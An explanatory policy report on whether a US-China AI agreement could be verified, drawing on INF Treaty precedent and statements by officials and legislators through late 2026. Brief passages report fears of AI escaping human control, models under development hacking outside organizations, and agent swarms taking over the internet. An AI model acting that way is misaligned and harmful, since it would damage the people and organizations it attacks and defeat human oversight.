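# Could an AI agreement with China be verified? What US officials have said

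## What verifying an AI agreement would mean, and who speaks for the United States

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Since 2021, US officials have argued over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) agreement with China could be verified. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote in May 2026 that both governments had grown more worried about models that could aid cyberattacks, worsen biological threats or escape human control. The two governments also compete over AI, and the United States uses export controls to limit which chips and chip-making tools companies may sell to China.

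By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. The reported terms give neither side a way to check on the other. Whether a further agreement would need such checks depends on what the two sides promise.

### The INF Treaty as a model

US officials who talk about verification usually have nuclear arms control in mind, and often the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles, both ballistic and cruise, that had a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Reagan said at the ceremony that the Soviet Union would remove over 1,500 deployed warheads and the United States about 400. He then quoted a Russian maxim, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev answered, "You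 repeat that at every meeting" (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987).

The U.S. Department of Defense describes the stages of checking in its summary of the treaty. Each side first declared its missiles in a shared database, then updated the figures every six months and gave notice of when and where it would destroy missiles. Inspectors made baseline visits to check the declared numbers. They also watched the destruction of missiles, visited sites that had closed, and kept a permanent watch at the gates of former missile factories. In the first year they carried out more than 230 on-site inspections, which are visits by foreign or international inspectors to a facility that an agreement covers, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

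Both countries also used national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence for checking another state without its help. Earlier US–Soviet treaties had relied on these alone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the INF Treaty as the first between the two countries to add intrusive methods. The United States made effective verification one of its conditions when talks began in 1981, but the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle only in the autumn of 1986.

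All of this was monitoring, which means collecting evidence, and someone still had to judge whether the evidence showed compliance or cheating. In the United States, the State Department publishes that judgement in a yearly report. In every edition from 2014 to 2018, it found Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, in violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). US officials later identified the forbidden weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile. In December 2018 the secretary of state gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia did not, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

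The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States reached its finding without them. The case gives some support to both sides of the AI debate. The United States detected Russia's cheating, but that did not bring Russia back into compliance, and five years passed between the first public finding and the US withdrawal. A delay that long would matter much more in AI, where a leading model can become outdated within months.

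### Four kinds of AI agreement

Few proposals for an AI agreement involve anything as intrusive as the INF Treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a paper for the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organizes talks between Chinese and Western scientists. It treats verification partly as a problem of turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Some promises would require much more checking than others.

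A statement of principle requires the least verification. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a declaratory commitment, meaning a public promise with no agreed way to check compliance. Neither government gained the right to inspect the other's command systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on the Lima understanding with an official dialogue on military uses of AI, which also would not have involved inspections.

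An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set one up in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published the day after the summit closed, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Either government can test the line by using it. Neither can be sure that the other will report an accident it would prefer to hide, but a government that hears nothing is in roughly the same position as it would be without a channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a fuller version with technical subgroups and a joint review after each incident, which would at least let one side question the other.

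Whether shared testing standards need verification depends on what the two countries promise. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests that they begin by comparing how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organize "red teams", the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. There is nothing to verify if officials only swap methods, but if each government promises that its developers will pass certain tests before release, the other needs evidence that the developers ran the tests, reported the results honestly and released the same model they tested. Singer points out that developers keep updating models after release. A test result from March may therefore reveal little about the model people are using in June.

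A cap or a pause demands the most verification. A cap limits how large or how capable AI systems may become, and a pause is an agreed halt or slowdown in developing more capable ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research. They made verification central to it because the parties do not trust each other. Their limits apply to compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models), and inspectors would have to account for the chips. Each side would need confidence that no large training run was going on somewhere it had not looked. Showing that no such run exists is much harder than counting missiles that the other side has declared. A missed violation would also do more harm here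 than under any weaker agreement, since the cheater could gain the lead that the cap was meant to prevent.

The word "superintelligence" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Scher and colleagues use it in the older sense, for a future AI far more capable than people. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has preferred "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for artificial intelligence in general, so when a member of the administration speaks of an "SI dialogue", the term covers today's systems.

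### Four objections that officials run together

An official who says the United States cannot make an AI deal with China may mean any of several things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

One claim about trust is that China would cheat. The evidence for or against it lies in China's record and in what China would gain by cheating. Even if China did cheat, the United States might detect it, as it did when Russia violated the INF Treaty.

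Another objection is that the United States could not detect cheating. Of the four objections, only this one concerns verification in the strict sense, and it would apply to a fairly honest partner as well as a dishonest one. Engineers and intelligence officers can test it, at least partly, by working out what detectable signs a hidden data center or a secret training run would leave.

Some officials worry that checks would expose American secrets. Inspections normally run both ways. The INF Treaty, for example, placed Soviet inspectors in the United States. In AI, private companies hold most of the secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warned that technical exchanges could help Chinese developers, and that a lead of even a few months might be important. It described comparing frameworks for managing risk as less dangerous. The same worry already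 shapes domestic policy. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, US agencies are building a classified test under a June 2026 executive order to determine which models count as "covered" because of their cyber abilities. The US government would be very unlikely to share that test with Chinese inspectors.

The last objection is that the United States should not accept limits even if checks worked perfectly. Trump came close to this position in September 2026, when he expressed reluctance about further guardrails because he thought the United States should keep its lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because his concern was competition, better satellites or chip tracking would not resolve it.

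The objections also conflict, because closer inspection makes cheating easier to detect but also makes it harder to protect secrets. A proposal that satisfies one critic may therefore alarm another. Officials who would refuse any limit can also cite the difficulty of verification, so it is risky to infer from such a remark that better verification would change their minds.

### Whose words count

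The president can commit the executive branch to a statement, a dialogue or an incident channel without a vote in Congress. The president's own words, and White House documents that record what was agreed, are therefore the best evidence of the US position. Chinese announcements are weaker evidence. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China listed an AI dialogue as a formal outcome while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, as Asia Society observed. The next president can also drop such commitments. The AI talks that the Biden administration opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of administration.

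The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates foreign and defense policy from the White House. Its senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the US side in Geneva. NSC officials speak for the president when they describe policy in office. Former officials speak only for themselves, but their accounts of talks they attended are still evidence of what happened there.

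The State Department both negotiates agreements and issues the yearly compliance judgements. Its arms control bureau deals with treaties and strategic stability, so it would be a natural choice to handle talks on a cap. In 2026, however, the Treasury took the lead on AI talks with China. Trump had put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. In a prepared speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent, the official closest to the talks, said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing models before release. According to Reuters's report of the speech, he did not mention verifying that either side does so.

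In Asia Society's view, this arrangement separates expertise from authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the government's deepest knowledge of model testing, but it relies on voluntary deals with companies and cannot block a release. The Treasury has influence with the president but a small staff and little history in AI. So even a sincere statement from Bessent about shared testing is little evidence that the government could carry it out.

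The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Reagan sent the Senate the INF Treaty with its data memorandum and inspection protocol, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* shows, so senators voted on the verification measures as well as the missile ban. They approved the treaty on 27 May 1988, and it took effect five days later. A cap or pause on AI would face the same vote if a president submitted it as a treaty.

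An individual member of Congress does not speak for anyone else in government. Members can introduce bills, question officials and vote on export controls. A senator's view of verification carries extra weight because senators, unlike House members, would have a vote on a treaty.

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US–China commission) to advise it on China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. The commission holds hearings and publishes a yearly report with recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. It has no power to negotiate. Witnesses at its hearings give their own views, even when the commission later quotes them.

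### Official US–China contacts on AI, 2023 to 2026

This list covers meetings between the two governments, not those between scholars or companies. In September 2026 both governments said the next round of their AI dialogue would be held by or in November. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports what the two presidents said about AI in Shenzhen that month but mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

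- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 14–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi meet, and China announces a new AI dialogue.
- 20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead trade talks that also cover AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
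- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on the dialogue and the incident channel, as both governments confirm in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi calls for coordination on AI security risks, and Trump for cooperation on super intelligence.
- 14–15 December 2026, Miami (planned): leaders of the G20 group of major economies meet; Trump says that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

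## The view that limits on AI cannot be verified

Some current and former US officials oppose limits on AI because they doubt that the United States could tell whether China was complying. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement holds back the side that honors it and gives the side that cheats an advantage. A limit that nobody can check would then be worse than no limit, even if both governments feared the technology.

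A commission that Congress created made the official case in 2021 that limits on AI cannot be verified. Former Biden officials and members of Congress have since made similar arguments, although several of them focus mainly on whether China can be trusted, which is a separate question.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body, separate from the US–China commission. Just before the NSCAI delivered its final report in March 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reported that the NSCAI had spent two years on strategies for bringing AI rapidly into US military operations. That purpose always made it likely to be wary of a ban.

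*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's final report, opposed a global treaty against autonomous weapons, which are roughly weapons that can find and attack targets without a person directing each step. One reason was that countries had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. The commission doubted that anyone could write a clear definition that excluded existing American weapons, some of which had used autonomous functions for decades.

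The commission also wrote that, even with an agreed definition, a ban would be impractical "because compliance could not be verified". It saw "no feasible technical manner" for states to show one another whether a weapon was autonomous, or that it lacked a certain capability. Foreign inspectors would need access at short notice to the weapon's code, which the commission expected states to refuse because it would create "unacceptable risks to the security of their systems".

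An inspector cannot learn enough by looking at the weapon from outside, but reading its code would reveal too much. This is a stronger objection than saying that software is hard to inspect. Inspectors under the INF Treaty avoided this problem because they did not need to study the missiles' guidance software.

The commission also wrote that commitments "from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones." It noted that neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It added that Russia had sent poorly performing robotic vehicles into combat in Syria, and that China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. One of these was the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertised as capable of lethal autonomous strikes.

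These examples are weak evidence that either country would cheat, because they show how Russia and China build, use and sell weapons when no treaty forbids it. A country can behave recklessly without a ban and still obey one, particularly if it fears what its rivals might build. Apart from these examples, the commission also expected a treaty to mainly put pressure on countries that already follow international law, meaning the United States and its allies. It thought that allies who signed without the United States would find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

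It concluded only that a ban was unverifiable "at present", and it left room for regulating particular technologies later, "when such an agreement could be verifiable". It also recommended several smaller steps.

One was a public statement that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, along with an effort to get similar statements from Russia and China. The commission conceded that such pledges "would not be verifiable" but thought "they could still be stabilizing". It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something harmful only because it expects the other to do the same. A government that believes its rival is keeping humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions, but verification is normally what provides that confidence. In an endnote, the commission also admitted that some leaders might automate launches because they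 trust machines more than people to carry out orders, and a pledge would not remove that motive. Biden and Xi issued a statement of this kind in 2024.

The commission also recommended a serious dialogue with China about how AI might cause a crisis to escalate. China had resisted a general strategic dialogue for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had recently shown interest in discussing military AI. The commission thought that talks with China and Russia could lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between US and Soviet ships and aircraft. The countries could also build "tripwires" into their systems to stop a conflict from escalating without a human decision. The United States would work with its allies to develop common standards for testing and using autonomous weapons.

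The commission also wanted the Defense and Energy departments to work on verification. A weapon could, for example, keep records of its operation that outsiders could authenticate. If one country suspected a violation, inspectors would spot-check the records for evidence of what the weapon had done, without having to read all of its code. This might answer the objection that inspection reveals too much. The commission still called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and said that binding limits on AI capabilities would probably need effective verification first.

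The commission's last proposal was research into features that would keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming AI weapons. The United States might share these features with Russia and China, as it had shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. But the commission was not sure that AI had a comparable safety device that would not also make the weapons better at fighting.

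The NSCAI report is therefore good evidence that an official US body considered a ban on autonomous weapons unverifiable in 2021. It is weaker evidence about a cap on frontier models, because the commission was writing about code inside weapons, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and did not analyze how inspectors might check a limit on training large models.

### Why AI may be harder to check than missiles

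Other speakers have supplied reasons that would apply to AI more broadly, often while discussing something else.

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Destroying a missile leaves one fewer missile, but even if an inspector watches someone delete a model, there may be another copy in a different building or country. NSCAI described AI algorithms as "inherently transmissible", although in that context it was worried about terrorists getting hold of them.

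Chris McGuire worked on technology and China at the National Security Council under Biden. In 2026, after leaving government, he raised a related concern in an interview with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that improved methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so in theory a small model on someone's own computer could eventually do any of the things that most worry officials. Mallaby had already pointed out that once users have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back.

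McGuire also said that no US law stops a Chinese developer from training entirely on American cloud services, and Mallaby suggested that a developer could hide its identity behind a front account. They were discussing gaps in export controls, but the same gaps would make an AI agreement harder to verify, because a country could keep its own data centers within an agreed limit and rent computers elsewhere for the forbidden work.

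Another difficulty is that civilian and military AI can use the same equipment. In remarks that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted on 26 June, Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, said that compute going into China for civil use "is the same compute" that goes there for military use. He was arguing against chip sales rather than discussing verification, but the overlap would matter to an agreement that restricted only military AI. An inspector who found a large cluster of chips would still have to determine what its owners were using it for.

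Individual weapons can be just as ambiguous. In Chivvis and Kahl's podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (21 November 2025), Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, described an American missile that homes in on radar. In one mode, the pilot detects an enemy radar, locks the missile onto it and fires. In the other, the pilot fires before there is a target, and the missile waits in the air until a radar turns on. Kahl used the example to explain why he could accept some autonomy in a weapon that people have good reason to trust. It also illustrates why NSCAI thought a ban would be hard to check, since an inspector could examine the missile closely and still not know which mode its crew would choose.

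The R Street Institute applies this reasoning to research, arguing that a program that obeys an AI treaty is indistinguishable from one that breaks it. Whether that is true depends on what the treaty restricts. If it bans research on a certain technique, the two programs might look identical, with the same staff working at the same computers. If it limits the size of data centers, inspectors would at least have a building to examine.

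R Street argues that AI has no measure equivalent to the tonnage of warships, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited. A treaty could cap a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that developers set during training, but the number of parameters does not indicate how capable a model is. Both sides could still build much more capable models without exceeding the cap.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another think tank, makes a similar objection in a July paper. It criticizes both governments for treating AI as a class of weapons that they could limit with the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. The institute argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a good argument against counting "AI weapons". But an agreement could instead limit the inputs the institute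 emphasizes, and chips and factories are physical objects that can be counted.

Kahl made the most direct statement by a former Biden official about counting. His interviewer, Christopher Chivvis, had remarked that arms control amounts to both sides agreeing to slow down. Kahl replied that observing and verifying a technology that "will be laced into everything" is "entirely different" from counting bombers on a runway or missiles in a field. He was talking about verification itself, since the difficulty he described comes from how widely people will use AI.

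These difficulties would affect some agreements much more than others. Copying is a severe problem for a ban on possessing or using an existing model, but less of a problem for a ban on training a new and larger one, since nobody can copy a model before it is trained. The lack of a unit for capability would undermine a cap on what models can do. A cap on compute could use chips as its unit, but negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap because of the improving methods McGuire described. If an agreement covered all civilian and military uses of AI in the same way, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart.

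The case that limits cannot be verified is therefore strongest for agreements that restrict how AI is used or what it can do. For a limit on large-scale training, the case depends on whether a country could hide the necessary chips and data centers, which cannot be answered just by pointing out that AI is software.

### Former Biden officials

McGuire has made the most categorical claim. He is unusually well placed to make it, because he was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy in the first Trump administration, before he worked on AI and China under Biden. He was out of office and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations when he wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He argued that China was very unlikely to accept meaningful limits. Even if it did, he wrote, "any agreement would be impossible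 to verify", and China would be unlikely to abide by it.

The first half of that statement is about verification and the second is about trust. McGuire gave several reasons for the claim about trust. He wrote that China sees safety talks as a way to gain access to technology, and that Chinese military strategists believe arms control helped to weaken the Soviet Union. In his view, Chinese leaders also lack an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which made American and Soviet leaders more willing to negotiate. He also said China has a poor record of keeping its arms control promises. He gave no technical reasons for the claim about verification, which is surprising given his background. He did not say which signs of cheating the United States would miss, or whether a limit on chips would be as hard to check as a limit on software.

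He also seemed to assume in the same essay that the United States could catch China cheating under the right conditions. He preferred "maximum pressure", meaning much tighter export controls that would widen the American lead. He thought China would be more likely to keep an agreement if it were far behind in AI, because it would "fear detection and reprisal" from a United States with better models. If superior AI would help Washington detect violations, verification is not impossible in principle. McGuire may have meant only that it is impossible now, while the gap between the two countries is small. That claim would be easier to defend, but it would make verification depend on American intelligence and leverage, both of which can change.

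In his essay, McGuire supported a dialogue that was limited to safety and excluded export controls. He called the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons sensible and important, but he thought nuclear launch decisions were probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. He argued that the United States should work now to create the conditions for a later agreement, rather than try to reach one in Beijing.

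In his interview with McGuire, Mallaby suggested that when the Biden administration planned its chip controls in 2022, it could have worked with China to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but decided it was "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead, which they believed they could achieve. They also did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. McGuire feared that the United States would have given away its technology and then lost.

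McGuire took part in the work, so his account is useful evidence of how the administration thought. But the reasons he gave were competition and distrust, and he did not say that officials had studied ways to check a joint arrangement and found them inadequate. Later in the conversation, he said he was not confident that China would keep its side of a deal if it caught up, and he did not think any state would have that confidence. So his distrust is partly about China and partly about the position of any country that depends on a powerful rival's promise.

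McGuire also accepted that rivals can sometimes cooperate on safety. Like NSCAI, he mentioned the locks that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States had worked quietly with Moscow on these because neither government wanted anyone to steal a weapon or use one without permission. For the same reason, neither would have gained much by cheating.

Seth Center, a former State Department official, led the American team at the 2024 talks in Geneva with Tarun Chhabra of the White House, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In September 2026, after he had left office, Center said that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI, as ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reported. Other Americans who had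 taken part in the talks complained in the same article that Chinese participants might only repeat prepared points and lack the authority to negotiate.

Brookings called the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch bears on verification only indirectly, because governments would need technical experts with real authority to agree on what inspectors could see and which records would count as evidence. A different Chinese delegation could fix that problem without making AI any easier to inspect. The criticism is not a claim that China would cheat or that the United States could not detect it.

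Kahl doubted verification but still wanted negotiations, and he saw the difficulty of checking as a reason to choose narrow subjects. In the podcast, he and Chivvis agreed that it was worth looking for common ground with China, though Kahl thought neither government would slow down, because both see AI as essential to their prosperity and security. He favored talks about a few catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or advanced systems escaping human control. He said the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against smallpox and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because they had a shared interest. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had one here too, since it is "obsessed with control".

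### Members of Congress

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised verification most directly in a letter of 13 May 2026, as Trump's delegation was meeting Chinese officials in Beijing. He wrote to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other senior officials. *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) contains the full text. Banks rejected the idea of an AI "grand bargain" or an arms control agreement with China. He argued that people who wanted one were ignoring the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception and non-compliance" and the "difficulties in monitoring and compliance" compared with nuclear agreements. He said America's adversaries had often violated those nuclear agreements anyway.

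Banks made claims about both trust and verification, but he did not explain why AI would be harder to monitor. His remark about nuclear treaties could also refer to a problem with enforcing treaties rather than detecting violations, as with Russia's breach of the INF Treaty.

The letter also proposes a test for deciding what to discuss with China. Banks thought it worth asking China to match a policy if the policy would be in America's interest even if China cheated. The test avoids the need for verification because the United States would not be relying on China to comply. A rule that American companies must report the theft of a powerful model to the government, which Banks raised as a possibility, might well pass. A pause would almost certainly fail, because the United States would accept it only if China paused too.

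Better verification would probably not persuade Banks to accept a pause. In the same letter, he wrote that America must be the first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, because such systems could quickly improve themselves. But he also wrote that there were unresolved questions about whether people could keep powerful AI under control, and asked the administration which policies it would discuss with China "even if we knew they would cheat".

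About a week later, Banks and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the leaders of the US intelligence agencies to prioritize monitoring Chinese AI. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), their letter of 21 May listed leading scientists, data center construction and the smuggling of advanced chips. The senators wanted this information for competition, not to check an agreement, but their request implies that American intelligence can learn something useful about the places and equipment that a limit on training would cover. Banks can consistently believe that such monitoring is worthwhile but would miss too much to support a treaty. Still, the two letters together suggest that he doubts how much monitoring can detect, rather than whether it can detect anything.

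After Trump returned from Beijing in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and did not see a path to cooperation at that point. He was commenting on a proposed dialogue that would not have limited either country's AI, and he thought it would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property. He made no claim about verification, though inspections could increase the risk of such theft.

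Skepticism did not follow party lines. In the same article, Republican James Lankford of Oklahoma supported the administration's plan for talks, which he said could help set parameters for some kind of international agreement. Democrat Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former State Department official, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details. Neither senator explained how the United States would check whether China kept its promises.

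## The view that the United States should race instead: the Trump administration and the US–China commission

Trump administration officials have usually given another reason for refusing to slow down. They predict that China would keep building more capable AI whatever the United States did, so an American pause would only give China the lead. Verification is relevant to this argument because good checks could show whether China had stopped. But the officials who make the argument seldom mention verification, and some want the United States to stay ahead even if China does stop.

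### Vance, Kratsios and Bessent

Vice President JD Vance first raised the argument as a question in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He worried that if China kept going, Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He did not say whether the United States could find out if China had paused.

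Vance sounded surer in a radio interview with the conservative host Glenn Beck, reported in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He put the United States about a year ahead of China, perhaps two, in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He called that "not very far ahead at all" and said that if China caught up, the United States might never regain its edge. His main concern was weapons, and he imagined a future battle in which Americans carried muskets and the Chinese carried modern rifles. None of this was about verification, and even a perfectly honest China would have worried him, since it could build those weapons without breaking any promise.

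Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected to international oversight itself. At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, he said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to bring AI under centralized control or global governance. This objection would apply to an international inspectorate however accurate its inspections were, because it concerns who holds authority. It would not necessarily rule out an agreement in which the United States and China inspected each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

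The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI verification system to help enforce the treaty that bans biological weapons. The proposal shows that the administration does not oppose international verification in every field. But because AI would be the inspectors' tool rather than the thing they inspect, the proposal offers little evidence about whether anyone could inspect AI.

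Treasury Secretary Bessent has predicted most directly that China would not pause. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, while preparing to lead the US side in AI talks with Beijing, he told a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

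The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the talks to cover a slowdown. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quoted Bessent's remark about pausing and pointed out that it rested on an assumption about China. Bessent gave only one reason for racing and did not say whether he had others, so if China agreed to cooperate, he might change his mind or find another reason to refuse.

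"The Chinese won't pause" could also mean either that China would refuse to sign an agreement or that it would sign one and secretly carry on. Bessent did not say which he meant. Verification could deal with cheating by exposing it. It would help with a refusal to sign only if Beijing was refusing because it feared that the Americans would cheat.

### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

Four days after Bessent's remark, the head of a leading American AI company publicly asked for a slowdown. Pressure for one had been growing for months. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that models they were still developing had hacked outside organizations. Both companies stopped training their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked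 the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing, so the companies' proposal included verification before the president responded to it.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) summarized a long essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Because one company acting alone would achieve little, he also asked democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Sam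 Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

Amodei had once shared the administration's view of China. In an essay earlier in 2026, he wrote that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop. One of his reasons was that there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. This was closer to an argument about verification than anything Vance or Bessent had said, and a working system of checks would have answered part of it.

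According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), a journalist asked Trump on 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He accepted that some regulation was necessary, without giving details, and said that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would never happen. He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

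The next day Trump phoned into a conference in Los Angeles where Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", Garekar reported. He described the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that would benefit China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Later in the autumn, he spoke more favorably of guardrails.

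Trump went further than Bessent, who said the United States could not stop because China would not. Trump said he wanted to keep the lead, and he doubted that the danger was real. On that view, the United States has no reason to want a pause even if China offers one and opens every data center to inspection.

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI czar and still co-chaired a White House advisory council on science and technology, attacked the companies' motives. He wrote on 13 September that Amodei's proposal looked like an attempt to use regulation to hold back newer competitors. He also told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post that Superville and Tang quoted, he wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, was to agree not to build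 it.

Bessent took a similar line in an interview, which *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described on 3 October. He said the administration wanted "safe acceleration" and the laboratories had to accept responsibility for safety. When the interviewer mentioned executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." He said government reviews of new models were voluntary, but the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

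This advice is hard to reconcile with what he had said in September. If the leading American laboratories all slowed down, the United States would slow down too, because those laboratories build its most capable models. If Bessent meant that one worried company could stop while its American rivals continued, that company would be in the position he thought the country must avoid. Amodei had asked for coordination for this reason.

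The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures", but he too said the country must not lose its edge over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow. Superville and Tang noted that neither man offered concrete steps. Neither asked how the United States would check on China.

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Chinese state media described the idea as a strategy for containing China, according to Hsiao. These reactions make Bessent's prediction more plausible, but they are a poor test of it. Beijing was responding to American executives whose own president had already dismissed them, and no US official had offered China a mutual pause with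 checks on both sides.

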